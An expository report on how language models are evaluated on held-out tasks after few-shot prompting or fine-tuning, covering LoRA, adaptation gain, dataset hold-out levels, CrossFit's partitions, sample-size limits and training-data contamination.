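# Few-shot and full fine-tuning of language models on unseen tasks: what transfer evaluations show about generalisation

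## What an adaptation test is

An adaptation test measures how well a language model performs a task that its developers kept out of its earlier task training, once it has been given some solved examples of that task. A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow a given passage. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output; large models have billions of them.

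In an adaptation test, a tester takes a trained model, chooses a task, supplies labelled examples (inputs with their correct answers), lets the model adapt, and scores it on new examples. Adaptation here means anything the tester does with task examples to make a trained model perform a particular task, whether or not the weights change. Researchers call each labelled example a shot, so a 32-shot test uses 32 of them. In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction or prompt but no labelled examples.

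### One test from start to finish

Entailment, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. A widely used dataset for it is RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a sample RTE item. The first sentence mentions a bet about the existence and mass of the top quark, a particle discovered in 1995. The second describes the top quark as the last of the six kinds of quark predicted by the standard theory of particle physics. The language model has to answer True or False. The right answer is False because the first sentence doesn't imply the second, even though a physicist might accept the second as true.

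Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, ran an adaptation test on RTE that includes every stage. They started with T5, a model that had learned to fill in masked stretches of text from a large unlabelled corpus. This stage is called pretraining. The next stage, upstream training, is training on other tasks before any training or testing on the held-out one. Other researchers had trained T5 further on a mixture of labelled datasets, each rewritten as prompts and answers, and had named the result T0. They left certain kinds of task, including entailment, out of the mixture so that they could test T0 on those later.

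Evaluators leave out a whole kind of task so that a model tested on one entailment dataset, for example, has not been trained on another. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) states that if the test is an entailment task, no entailment dataset may appear in the upstream training, though translation and sentiment analysis datasets may. Some rules are looser, and *OPT-IML* (2022) distinguishes fully held-out tasks from partially and fully supervised ones.

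For RTE, Liu and colleagues drew 32 labelled examples from the dataset's own training set, following Brown and colleagues, who had stopped at 32 because more would not reliably fit into GPT-3's prompt. Because results depend on which examples are drawn, they drew five different sets and reported the median result. They then trained for 1,000 steps on eight examples at a time, or about 250 passes over the same 32 examples. After that much repetition, a high score on those 32 would prove very little, so the model has to be scored on other examples.

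For each new item, the model computes the probability of each permitted answer, and the tester counts the item as correct if the right answer ranks highest. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%. T0 scored 81.2% on RTE with no examples and 85.6% after adaptation.

### Three ways to use the examples

The simplest method is to put the examples in the prompt. The tester writes out 32 sentence pairs with their answers, adds a new pair without one, and lets the model continue the text. This is called in-context learning, or ICL. The weights don't change, and whatever the model picks up from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt does. ICL needs no training run, but the model has to process all the examples again for each prediction. Liu and colleagues estimate that k examples multiply the computation by about k + 1, so a 32-shot answer takes about 33 times as much computation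 as a zero-shot one. Storing intermediate results can save much of this when the examples stay the same, but for most tasks Brown and colleagues drew a fresh set for every test item.

Fine-tuning uses the examples to change the model instead. In full-parameter fine-tuning every weight may move. Training starts from the pretrained weights and repeatedly nudges them so as to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answers low probability:

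$$L(\Phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in Z}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here Φ stands for all the weights and Z for the set of labelled examples. Each x is an input, each y its correct answer, and y_t is the answer's t-th token, which the model predicts from the input and the tokens before it. In the quark example, the answer may be the single token "False". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.4, the example adds 0.92 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. The formula is the same whether Z contains 32 sentence pairs or several hundred thousand.

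Full-parameter fine-tuning produces a complete new model for each task, which is a burden when the model is large. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, uses the same kind of training but changes or adds only a small number of parameters. One such method, Liu and colleagues' (IA)³, multiplies the network's internal signals by learned vectors. The best known is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in *LoRA* (2021).

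LoRA works on one weight matrix at a time. Call the pretrained matrix W₀ and suppose it has d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. An input passes through W₀ as before. Alongside, A squeezes the same input down to r numbers, B expands those to d numbers, and the network adds the result to the output of W₀. Training adjusts only A and B. Since B starts out as all zeros, BA is zero too, and the adapted model begins exactly where the pretrained one stood. (In practice a constant, α/r, scales the product.)

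Full-parameter fine-tuning may change all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. At rank 8, B and A hold 4,096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 as many. *BaRA* (2026), which develops a variant of the method, gives the general formula: for a d by d matrix, using rank r reduces the trained numbers from d² to 2rd. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only some of the matrices in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and the file they had to keep for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

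Every change LoRA makes to the matrix has to pass through those r numbers, so it can match full-parameter fine-tuning only if the task calls for a simple change. Hu and colleagues conjectured that this is usually the case. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most of them. They also note that a gap to full-parameter fine-tuning often remains on complex tasks.

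Controlled comparisons are needed to tell which method generalises best, and the answer seems to depend on the test. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Gummadi and Terzi, 2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages, where no test item can have leaked into the training data. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on strings like those in the examples, but the two did equally well on strings that differed systematically from the examples.

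### Two meanings of "fully fine-tuned"

The word "full" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Hu and colleagues use "full fine-tuning" to mean that training may change all the parameters. Other writers call a model fully fine-tuned when it has trained on the task's whole training set, which this report calls full-data fine-tuning. The two are independent, since one can train every weight of a model on 16 examples, or a fraction of a percent of the weights on a hundred thousand.

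All four combinations occur. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) trained all the weights of Meta's OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on as few as 16 examples. The full-data entries in the table below are for RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes RTE.

| | A few labelled examples | The whole training set |
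|---|---|---|
| **All parameters** | OPT models on 16 examples (Mosbach and colleagues) | RoBERTa-large, 355 million parameters trained; GLUE average 88.9 (baseline in Hu and colleagues) |
| **Few parameters** | T0 with (IA)³ on 20 to 70 examples (Liu and colleagues) | RoBERTa-large with LoRA, 0.8 million parameters trained; GLUE average 89.0 (Hu and colleagues) |

ICL has no place in the table, since it trains no parameters.

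A comparison is easy to interpret when it varies either the number of trained parameters or the amount of data, but not both. In the GLUE comparison, the model and data stay fixed while the number of trained parameters falls by a factor of more than 400, and the average score hardly changes. Liu and colleagues made the same comparison with few examples. On RTE, the three-billion-parameter version of T0 reached 79.8% when they trained all its weights and 78.3% with LoRA, but results varied by far more than this difference across example sets and prompts. Wei and colleagues instead varied the amount of data, training a small number of parameters on held-out tasks once with 32 examples and once with the full training set.

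Many well-known comparisons change several things at once. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's 32-shot score on RTE, 69.0%, with the 71.7% of BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model. BERT-Large had been fine-tuned on the training sets of SuperGLUE, the benchmark that includes this version of RTE, with about 125,000 examples in total. The comparison therefore varies the model, the method of adaptation and the amount of data. The scores show that a very large model with 32 examples in its prompt could come close to a small one with ordinary training, a new result in 2020. They don't show whether prompting is a better or worse way to use an example than fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues criticise much earlier work for the same problem, since it typically compared in-context learning in a model of GPT-3's size with fine-tuning in one about 500 times smaller.

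### Final score and adaptation gain

The adaptation gain is a model's score after adaptation minus the same model's zero-shot score. It is needed to measure how much the examples contributed, which even a clean comparison does not show.

Suppose two models are given a True-or-False entailment test (the numbers are invented). Model A scores 84% with no examples and 86% after 32, a gain of 2 points. Model B starts at 52%, hardly better than guessing, and reaches 78%, a gain of 26 points. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs a working entailment checker, but its score almost entirely reflects earlier training, since it could already do the task without examples. Model B is the more interesting case for studying how much a model can gain from 32 examples, though a ranking by final score would put it second.

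In real results too, the task with the higher final score can show the smaller gain. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short text, GPT-3 went from 78.9% with no examples to 79.3% with a prompt full of them. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it went from 14.4% to 41.5%, a gain of 27 points but a much lower final score.

A gain can also be negative. When Liu and colleagues put examples in T0's prompt, its performance fell as they added more, probably because its upstream training had used prompts without examples. But fine-tuning the same model on examples raised its score, so the gain depends on both the model and the method of adaptation.

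An adaptation test also depends on getting the baseline right. T0's score on RTE rose 4.4 points, from 81.2% to 85.6%, but part of that gain came from Liu and colleagues first training the added (IA)³ parameters on the upstream mixture. Without that step, the score after adaptation was 84.5%, a gain of 3.3 points. A poor zero-shot prompt would also inflate the gain by lowering the starting score, which would make the examples look more useful than they were.

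A large gain also doesn't show why the model improved. Model B may have learned from the 32 examples what it means for one sentence to imply another. Or it may already have been able to recognise implication, and needed the examples only to identify the task, because a question like the quark item is easily mistaken for one about whether the second sentence is true.

When a model does well on a held-out task after 32 examples, some of the success may come from pretraining, some from upstream training on other tasks, and some from the examples themselves. To isolate the effect of upstream training, one can adapt two versions of a model, one with that training and one without, and compare the results. Wei and colleagues did this on held-out tasks, with the same small set of trainable parameters in both versions. The version with upstream training did better, in many cases by more than 10% when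 there were only 32 examples. Since the upstream tasks were of different kinds from the held-out ones, something the model learned from them evidently carried over.

It is harder to determine how much the examples in the prompt contribute to a model's performance. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task "from scratch" from its prompt or recognised one it had met in training, and they suspected that the answer varied by task. They thought the ability to translate must come from pretraining, and that artificial word puzzles were the best candidates for real learning from the prompt. In one puzzle, the model had to remove stray punctuation inserted between the letters of a word. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples and 67% with many, which they interpreted as a sign that it had learned the puzzle from the prompt. This interpretation depends on both the large gain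 and the assumption that nothing like the puzzle occurred in the training data, which they thought likely but could not confirm.

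## How datasets and tasks are held out

Researchers call a task "unseen" whether upstream training left out some of its examples, a whole dataset, or every dataset of that kind. Readers need to know which of these was held out to judge a score. Meta's *OPT-IML* evaluated the same models at all three levels, so its results help show how the levels differ.

### One dataset at three levels

RTE, the entailment dataset from the quark example, can be the test set at any of the three levels. Suppose a tester always scores the model on the same RTE items and changes only the upstream training. The other relevant dataset is MNLI, a much larger collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

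| Upstream training contains | RTE then tests | Name in *OPT-IML* |
|---|---|---|
| RTE's own training set | New examples of a trained task | Fully supervised |
| MNLI but not RTE | A held-out dataset | Partially supervised |
| No inference dataset at all | A held-out task | Fully held-out |

If the training mixture includes RTE's own training set, the model has trained on sentence pairs that the same people collected in the same way as the test pairs. It may have learned how often the answer is True, or what kind of wording tends to go with False. A high score shows that the model can generalise to new examples from the same dataset, which is the usual aim of supervised learning.

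If the tester removes RTE from the training data but leaves MNLI in, RTE becomes a held-out dataset. The model has already had a lot of practice judging implication, but RTE has different sentences and a different set of labels. The quark item would be "neutral" in MNLI, since the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. RTE has no neutral label, so the item is labelled False, as contradictions are. The model can learn this relabelling from a few RTE examples. A steep rise in its score after 32 shots would therefore be unsurprising, and wouldn't show that it had learned entailment from those examples.

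RTE counts as a held-out task only if upstream training also excludes MNLI and every other natural language inference dataset. The model then has had no upstream training on this task, though it may have encountered it in pretraining.

Models have made large gains on RTE when it was held out of training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that the version of T5 used to build T0 had a median zero-shot score of 51.8% on RTE across ten prompts, about the same as guessing. Upstream training on other kinds of task raised the median to 81.2%. The largest model in *OPT-IML*, with 175 billion parameters, improved from 54.0% to 73.4% on RTE with prompts from the same public collection. Its zero-shot score on MNLI, which was also held out, rose from 31.8%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, to 61.1%.

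Training on other kinds of task can help a great deal with inference. Neither team reported a version that included MNLI but not RTE in upstream training, so it is unclear how much more MNLI would have helped.

Scores on a held-out task can also vary widely depending on which other datasets a model was trained on. Webson and colleagues also trained T0+, a version of T0 with ten additional datasets, none of them for inference, and its median score on RTE was 65.0%. Adding six more non-inference datasets raised the median to 84.8%. (They write that scores rose on every inference dataset from T0 to T0+, but their full results show that scores fell on RTE and two others.) The three models' medians on RTE spanned about 20 points, although the task was equally unseen by all of them.

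*OPT-IML* shows why it helps to test models at more than one level of holding out. Its benchmark has 1,991 tasks from eight earlier collections, sorted into more than 100 categories. With no examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 87.6 on question-answering datasets it had trained on and 69.3 on held-out ones. The datasets differ, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of holding out alone. A more informative experiment varied the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024 and kept the test tasks fixed. With more training tasks, scores rose on held-out datasets and held-out tasks but did not change on trained tasks. Testing only on new examples of trained tasks would have missed this benefit.

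### Keeping copies out

Removing a dataset by name is not enough, because benchmarks share material. SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, appears in almost all of the eight collections used to build *OPT-IML*. Meta's researchers therefore searched every pair of training and evaluation tasks for shared runs of 13 consecutive tokens. They inspected by hand the pairs in which more than 1% of the evaluation set overlapped with the training task, about 14,000 in all. They removed one task from a pair if they judged that training on one would give an unfair advantage on the other, but kept pairs that drew on a common resource such as Wikipedia and had unrelated answers.

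The inspection step matters because overlapping text can be harmless or can invalidate the evaluation. If one task is to identify a paragraph's topic and another is to translate the same paragraph into French, training on the first reveals little about the answers to the second. If both tasks use the same question in slightly different words, the model may reproduce an answer memorised in training.

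Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, used a blunter rule for their collection of 1,616 tasks. They dropped every training task that came from the same source dataset as any test task. Setting aside 154 test tasks left 1,462, of which they could use at most 1,271 for training. The rule evidently excluded nearly 200 tasks, many of which were probably safe to train on, but it meant that nobody had to judge thousands of pairs of tasks for overlap.

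Without some such rule, a dataset can end up on both sides of the split. Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CROSSFIT*, list 160 tasks, and RTE is there twice, once from the GLUE benchmark and once from SuperGLUE. If one divides 160 tasks at random into 120 for training, 20 for development and 20 for testing, the chance that either copy lands in training and the other in testing is

$$2 \times \frac{20}{160} \times \frac{120}{159} \approx 0.19$$

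In almost one random split out of five, then, a model would be tested on RTE as an unseen task after training on RTE.

### What counts as a task

Copies are easy to define, but it is harder to decide which datasets belong to the same task. That decision determines what is held out, because a rule that removes a whole task removes every dataset the researchers have grouped under it.

Webson and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks and held out four, including inference, coreference resolution (deciding what a pronoun or noun phrase refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They chose these three because people can do them without special training. Hardly anyone has practised classifying sentence pairs as entailments, for example, yet most people find it intuitive.

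They held out sentence completion because they feared it was too close to inference. The task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. If a story says that a man dropped a glass on a stone floor, choosing "it broke" as the next sentence takes much the same judgement as deciding whether the first sentence makes the second likely. Strict logical entailment is narrower, but most inference datasets aren't clearly limited to it. The researchers found no clear boundary between the two tasks, so they removed the whole category from training.

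Sanh and colleagues kept paraphrase datasets in training when they tested inference, although both tasks involve judging how the meanings of two sentences are related. Wei and colleagues dropped paraphrase data whenever they tested inference. Both teams report RTE, an inference dataset, as a held-out task, but Sanh and colleagues' model had already been trained on paraphrase data.

It is debatable whether entailment counts as an unseen task for a model trained on paraphrases. A paraphrase requires implication in both directions, while entailment requires it in only one. One of T0's developers looked through RTE and another inference dataset and found almost no entailments that were also paraphrases. The team also cited an earlier finding that training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE lowered the RTE score. But every true paraphrase is a valid entailment, so a model trained on paraphrases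 sees many positive examples of the relation it is later tested on. The scarcity of paraphrases in the test set shows that the items differ from those in training, but not that they require a different skill.

Question answering is harder to divide into tasks. It can be split by content, so that history and physics are different tasks, or by format, so that multiple-choice questions are one task and free-answer questions another. Webson and colleagues thought content was the better principle, since most people would regard history and physics exams as different tasks whatever the format. But they couldn't find workable lines between subjects, so they grouped by format. The label "commonsense" covered anything from physical intuition to American cultural norms, and they admitted that they found most of one supposedly grade-school science set hard to answer themselves. Grouping by format misses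 some overlaps between tasks. For example, a dataset called ReCoRD looks like question answering, but its questions amount to asking what a missing name refers to, which is coreference. They kept ReCoRD out of T0's training, but thought it impractical to search every dataset for such cases.

Ye and colleagues avoided these disputes by defining a task as a set of training, development and test examples, which makes every dataset its own task. This definition is clear and easy to apply, but it makes "unseen task" a much weaker phrase. For example, RTE would count as unseen for a model trained on MNLI, even though both are textual entailment datasets.

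The weaker sense of "held out" is still in use. In *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eight Chinese-language tasks and adapted it, without using target labels, to ten others that they describe as absent from source training. One of the ten is OCNLI, an inference dataset, but the training tasks included another inference dataset, CMNLI. OCNLI is therefore a held-out dataset but not a held-out task, like RTE when MNLI is left in training. Three more of the ten are also closely related to training datasets. COTE-BD and CoteDp belong to the same family as COTE-MFW, and TNews is a news-classification dataset like THUCNews.

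The overlap matters because Zhang and colleagues' method starts from the weights trained on the source task most similar to the new one. For OCNLI, that task is presumably CMNLI. They report an average accuracy of 78.0% on the ten "unseen tasks", against 75.5% for the best competing method. The comparison is fair, since all the methods were tested on the same ten tasks. But the result shows that the method is good at reusing related training, and is much weaker evidence of how it would perform on kinds of task the model has never been trained on.

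### CrossFit's eight partitions

Of these studies, CrossFit tests most systematically whether the choice of upstream tasks matters as much as these disputes imply. Ye and colleagues collected 160 English-language datasets and rewrote them so that both input and output are plain text. They sorted the datasets into classification, question answering, text generation and other tasks, with finer groups inside each. Then they drew up eight partitions, each with its own upstream tasks and test tasks.

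The model was BART-Base, which has 139 million parameters and is small by today's standards. In every partition, it was trained on the upstream tasks and then fine-tuned on a small training set for each test task, with 16 examples per class for classification and 32 examples for most other tasks. The baseline was BART-Base fine-tuned on the same small sets without the upstream training.

They tried four kinds of upstream training. The simplest, multi-task training, mixes the examples from all the upstream tasks and trains on them as usual. The other three are meta-learning methods, which look for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task quickly. MAML, for example, takes a training step on some examples of an upstream task, tests the result on other examples of that task, and changes the original weights so that the test would have gone better:

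$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{practice}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{check}}(\theta')$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for the weights after the practice step, and α and β for the sizes of the two steps. First-order MAML and Reptile approximate the same idea with less computation.

Since the test tasks use seven different metrics, the researchers couldn't simply average the scores. They defined the average relative gain, or ARG:

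$$\text{ARG} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i^{\text{upstream}} - s_i^{\text{direct}}}{s_i^{\text{direct}}}$$

The average relative gain (ARG) is the mean, over the m test tasks, of the relative change in score when upstream training precedes fine-tuning, compared with fine-tuning alone. In the paper's worked example, upstream training raises the score on one task from 50% to 70%, a relative gain of 40%, and lowers it on another from 40% to 30%, a relative loss of 25%, so the ARG is (40% − 25%) / 2 = 7.5%.

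Average relative gain (ARG) compares scores from models that have already adapted to the test task, so it measures what upstream training adds, not the adaptation gain from the few examples. It also gives more weight to tasks with low starting scores. A rise from 5% to 10% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 12.5%, though most people would think the second more useful. A single very hard task can therefore dominate the average.

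| Partition | Upstream tasks | Test tasks | ARG, multi-task training | ARG, three meta-learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 120 of all kinds | 20 of all kinds | 35.06% | 22.69 to 28.50% |
| Classification only | 45 classification | 10 classification | 11.68% | 9.37 to 13.36% |
| Half classification | 23 classification, 22 other | the same 10 | 11.82% | 9.69 to 14.34% |
| No classification | 45 other | the same 10 | 11.91% | 9.33 to 14.14% |
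| Inference held out | 57 other classification | 8 inference | 16.94% | 12.30 to 14.46% |
| Paraphrase held out | 61 other classification | 4 paraphrase | 18.21% | 17.90 to 21.57% |
| Reading comprehension held out | 42 other question answering | 9 reading comprehension | 32.81% | 27.28 to 28.85% |
| Multiple choice held out | 29 other question answering | 22 multiple choice | 12.20% | 4.69 to 7.67% |

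Upstream training helped on average in all eight partitions. The meta-learning methods had no clear advantage over plain multi-task training, which did best in four partitions, while at least one meta-learning method beat it in the other four. The effect varied across tasks. Over all methods and partitions, about 51% of test tasks improved by more than 5% in relative terms, 36% stayed within 5%, and 13% got worse by more than 5%.

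The tasks that did worse after upstream training included judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable and splitting web addresses into words. Ye and colleagues suspect that such tasks resemble BART's pretraining, in which it learned to repair damaged text, and that upstream training made it forget some of what it had learned. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The three partitions with the same ten test tasks are the most informative, because only the upstream tasks change. The test tasks are all classification tasks, but training on other classification tasks gave no advantage. The gain was 11.68% after training on 45 classification tasks, 11.91% after training on 45 non-classification tasks, and 11.82% after training on half of each. The meta-learning methods show no clear advantage for classification training either.

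Ye and colleagues found the result surprising but encouraging, since a model can evidently gain from tasks that look nothing like the target. They also acknowledged that their task categories were "flawed", because the categories rest on each task's format and goal, which are only one aspect of how similar two tasks are.

Some test tasks appear in more than one partition, but their results don't differ between partitions in a consistent way. RACE-High, a set of multiple-choice questions from reading exams, gained 26.7% from multi-task training in the random partition but only 7.3% when multiple choice was held out, so it may have benefited from training on related tasks. ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, gained only 1.3% in the random partition and 6.5% when multiple choice was held out. The two partitions also differ in size, with 120 upstream tasks in one and 29 in the other,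 so even the RACE-High result could have another cause.

### Does a different category mean far transfer?

A high score on a held-out category is not enough on its own to show far transfer, in which a model applies what it learned to a very different kind of task. In CrossFit, classification tasks and other tasks were equally good preparation for classification. Either the distance between tasks hardly matters, or the categories don't measure it, since tasks in different categories can have a good deal in common.

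Format is the most obvious candidate for what transfers. Every CrossFit task has text as both input and output. Before upstream training, BART had learned to restore corrupted passages and had probably had little practice at reading a question and writing a one-word answer. Nearly any upstream task would teach it to do this, whether the task was classifying the sentiment of a film review or naming the capital of a country. This would account for the equal gains. Ye and colleagues also found that eight times as much data for every upstream task improved the ARG by only about 4%, as one might expect if much of what transfers is simple and quick to learn. Upstream training on the same tasks with shuffled labels would have helped to separate the effects of format and content, but they report no such control.

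Training format can also make a large difference to performance on held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues trained versions of their model on bare inputs and outputs, without written instructions, and then gave them instructions at test time. These versions did substantially worse on held-out kinds of task than the version trained with instructions, although all were trained on the same underlying tasks. Some of what transferred must therefore have been familiarity with following written instructions.

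In *OPT-IML*, adding 0.5% dialogue data to upstream training lowered the zero-shot score on stereotype detection from 58.9 to 51.9 and on word analogies from 17.2 to 10.4. When the researchers examined the errors, they found that the model had become worse at producing answers in the required form, and they warned against concluding that it had become more biased. A large gain on a held-out category may likewise mean that the model has learned to answer in the right form without understanding the subject any better.

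Changing the prompt can produce such a jump without any training. T0's median score on HellaSwag, the test of choosing endings, was 33.7% when the prompts contained instructions and rose to 57.9% when Webson and colleagues removed them. The weights were the same, so the model must already have had the ability.

Datasets in different categories can also share text. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by understanding the situation, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." In one dataset, WSC, the task is to identify what "it" refers to. Another, WNLI, replaces the pronoun with a candidate, producing "The trophy is too big", and the task is to decide whether this follows from the original. CrossFit's list puts WNLI under inference and WSC under other classification, though both come from the same source. A tester who holds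 out only inference can therefore leave reworded versions of the test puzzles in training. T0 avoided this problem because its developers held out coreference along with inference. Searching for shared runs of words, as Meta's researchers did, would probably catch the overlap too.

Shared skills are harder to deal with because a search for matching text won't find them. Recent inference and coreference datasets require a lot of everyday knowledge, as do many question-answering datasets that remain in training. Reading comprehension also involves working out what a passage implies. If a model gets better at this by answering questions and then does well on RTE, the transfer is real and useful, but whether it counts as near or far depends on whether tasks are grouped by name or by what they require.

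A category label is therefore weak evidence of how far a held-out task is from the training tasks, and a claim of far transfer needs other evidence. Researchers can look for shared sources, as *OPT-IML* and Wang and colleagues did. They can also remove related categories one at a time, keeping the total amount of upstream training constant, and see whether the score falls. If the score on RTE did not fall after paraphrase, sentence completion and reading comprehension were removed as well as inference, the case for far transfer would be much stronger than it is with only inference removed. None of these studies carried out the full series of removals.

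### Nine datasets are a sample of nine

Even with a perfect split, researchers easily overestimate how much data they have on whether a result generalises to other tasks. T0's main evaluation has many thousands of test items, but these come from only nine held-out datasets. Webson and colleagues count eleven because they score the three rounds of ANLI, an inference dataset, separately. They report that T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the eleven, which becomes seven of nine if ANLI is counted once.

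More items make the score on each dataset more precise. They do nothing to show what would happen on a tenth dataset. Suppose the true gains from upstream training vary between tasks with variance σ²_task, and a tester measures m tasks with n items each. If one treats the tasks as independent draws, the variance of the average gain is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{g}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{mn}$$

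As n grows, the second term shrinks to nothing and the first stays as it was. Only more tasks can reduce it.

T0 has a higher published median zero-shot score than the original T5 on all nine datasets, counting the average of the three ANLI rounds as one. The gains range from 5.9 points on HellaSwag to 45.9 on StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story. The average gain is 21.6 points, with a standard deviation of 17.2. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of nine gives a standard error of 5.7, and the usual 95% interval for the average runs from about 8 to 35 points.

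Testing on more items per dataset would barely narrow that interval. If the limited number of items gave each of the nine gains an error of 3 points, removing that error would reduce the standard error only from 5.7 to 5.6.

The effective sample size may be even smaller than nine, because the datasets belong to only four kinds of task and datasets of the same kind tend to resemble each other. The average gains are about 28 points for inference, 29 for sentence completion, 8 for coreference and 7 for word sense. For a claim about new kinds of task, the sample is these four averages. Their mean is 18 points, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 37.

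These intervals are rough because they treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, when the researchers chose them from well-known English datasets with easily scored answers. The intervals also don't reflect the fact that all nine gains are positive. If upstream training were as likely to hurt as to help, and the datasets were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. The results are therefore good evidence that T0's upstream training helps on tasks like these, but poor evidence of how much it would help on another one.

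CrossFit's partitions are also limited by how few tasks they hold out. The figure for held-out paraphrase comes from four datasets and the one for inference from eight. The comparison between classification and other upstream tasks uses ten, which is too few to rule out a modest advantage for either, although using the same ten throughout removes some of the noise. Testing four training methods on the same ten tasks provides less evidence than testing forty tasks would, because tasks that gained from one method tended to gain from another. Ye and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between the gains from multi-task training and MAML in the random partition.

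A tester with a fixed budget should add more tasks before adding more items per task. Wang and colleagues spread 15,310 test items across 154 tasks, with at most 100 per task. At 100 items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. If gains vary between tasks as much as T0's did, with a standard deviation of 17 points, eliminating that error would narrow the confidence interval for the average gain by only about 4%. However, the 154 tasks fall into 12 categories, so for a claim about new kinds of task the sample size is closer to 12. The same reasoning applies to testing agents in held-out environments.

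Researchers can also hold out more kinds of task from a limited collection by training a separate model for each one. T0 is a single model, so it couldn't train on any category held out for testing, and its developers held out only four. Wei and colleagues instead trained a model for each category they tested, using everything except that category and any closely related ones. This let them evaluate ten kinds of task from a collection of about the same size, but each required a new round of upstream training, which took around 60 hours on 128 processor cores.

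## Whether an unseen task was really unseen

A task held out of upstream training can still appear in pretraining data. RTE dates from 2009, and developers build pretraining corpora largely from the web, where copies of well-known datasets, tutorials that use them and papers that quote their items are easy to find. T0's developers chose every dataset in their upstream mixture, but they did not control the text used to pretrain T5, the model they started from.

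Comparing two versions of one model gives some protection against the effects of task data in the pretraining corpus. T0 and the T5 model it came from share their pretraining, so any RTE material in the corpus was available to both. T5 still did little better than guessing on RTE, so such material was not enough for it to do the task when prompted. Upstream training may still have helped T0 use that material. Comparisons between models from different developers lack this protection because each model has its own corpus.

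### Three kinds of exposure

The most familiar kind is test-data contamination, in which the training data contains the test items. If the quark item appears there with the answer False, the model can answer correctly from memory, so its score is not evidence that it can handle even new RTE examples.

Task contamination is the presence of other labelled examples of the same task, such as RTE's training set, in a model's training data. The test items are still new to the model, so a high score may reflect real skill at entailment. But if the model has already trained on 2,000 examples, a 32-shot test doesn't measure how well it does the task after seeing only 32.

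Developers can also deliberately train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses, without including anything from the benchmark. They might use thousands of multiple-choice questions from other sources before testing the model on a multiple-choice benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, since people want models that can answer questions, but they show that it can badly distort comparisons between models.

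### Datasets from before and after the training data

A model can't have trained on a dataset that did not exist when its developers collected its training data. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used this fact to look for earlier exposure to test tasks in 12 models, five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven with open weights. They tested each model on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. Of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, 136 involved a dataset older than the model's training data and 56 a newer one.

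Models beat the majority baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with no examples and with a few. This baseline is the score for always giving the dataset's most common answer.

Li and Flanigan added three more direct checks:

- They searched the instruction-tuning data of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of each task. Vicuna's data had 33 entailment examples, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But Alpaca's largest improvement, 24.2 points, was on a dataset for which they found no examples.
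- They asked models to produce training examples for each task. Every GPT-3 model from davinci-001 onwards could do this for RTE.
- They had models write database queries for Spider, a dataset of questions paired with queries, without telling them the names of the tables and columns. A query that matches the dataset's word for word, names included, almost certainly comes from memory. The number of exact matches had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy across models, though they could not determine how much of the accuracy was due to contamination.

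A positive result from these checks is strong evidence that a model saw the task in training, but a negative result does little to rule that out. For instance, the search found eight examples of a sentiment task in Alpaca's training data, yet Alpaca did not produce any when prompted.

The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51 pairs in which the dataset was newer than the training data and the model could not produce examples of the task.

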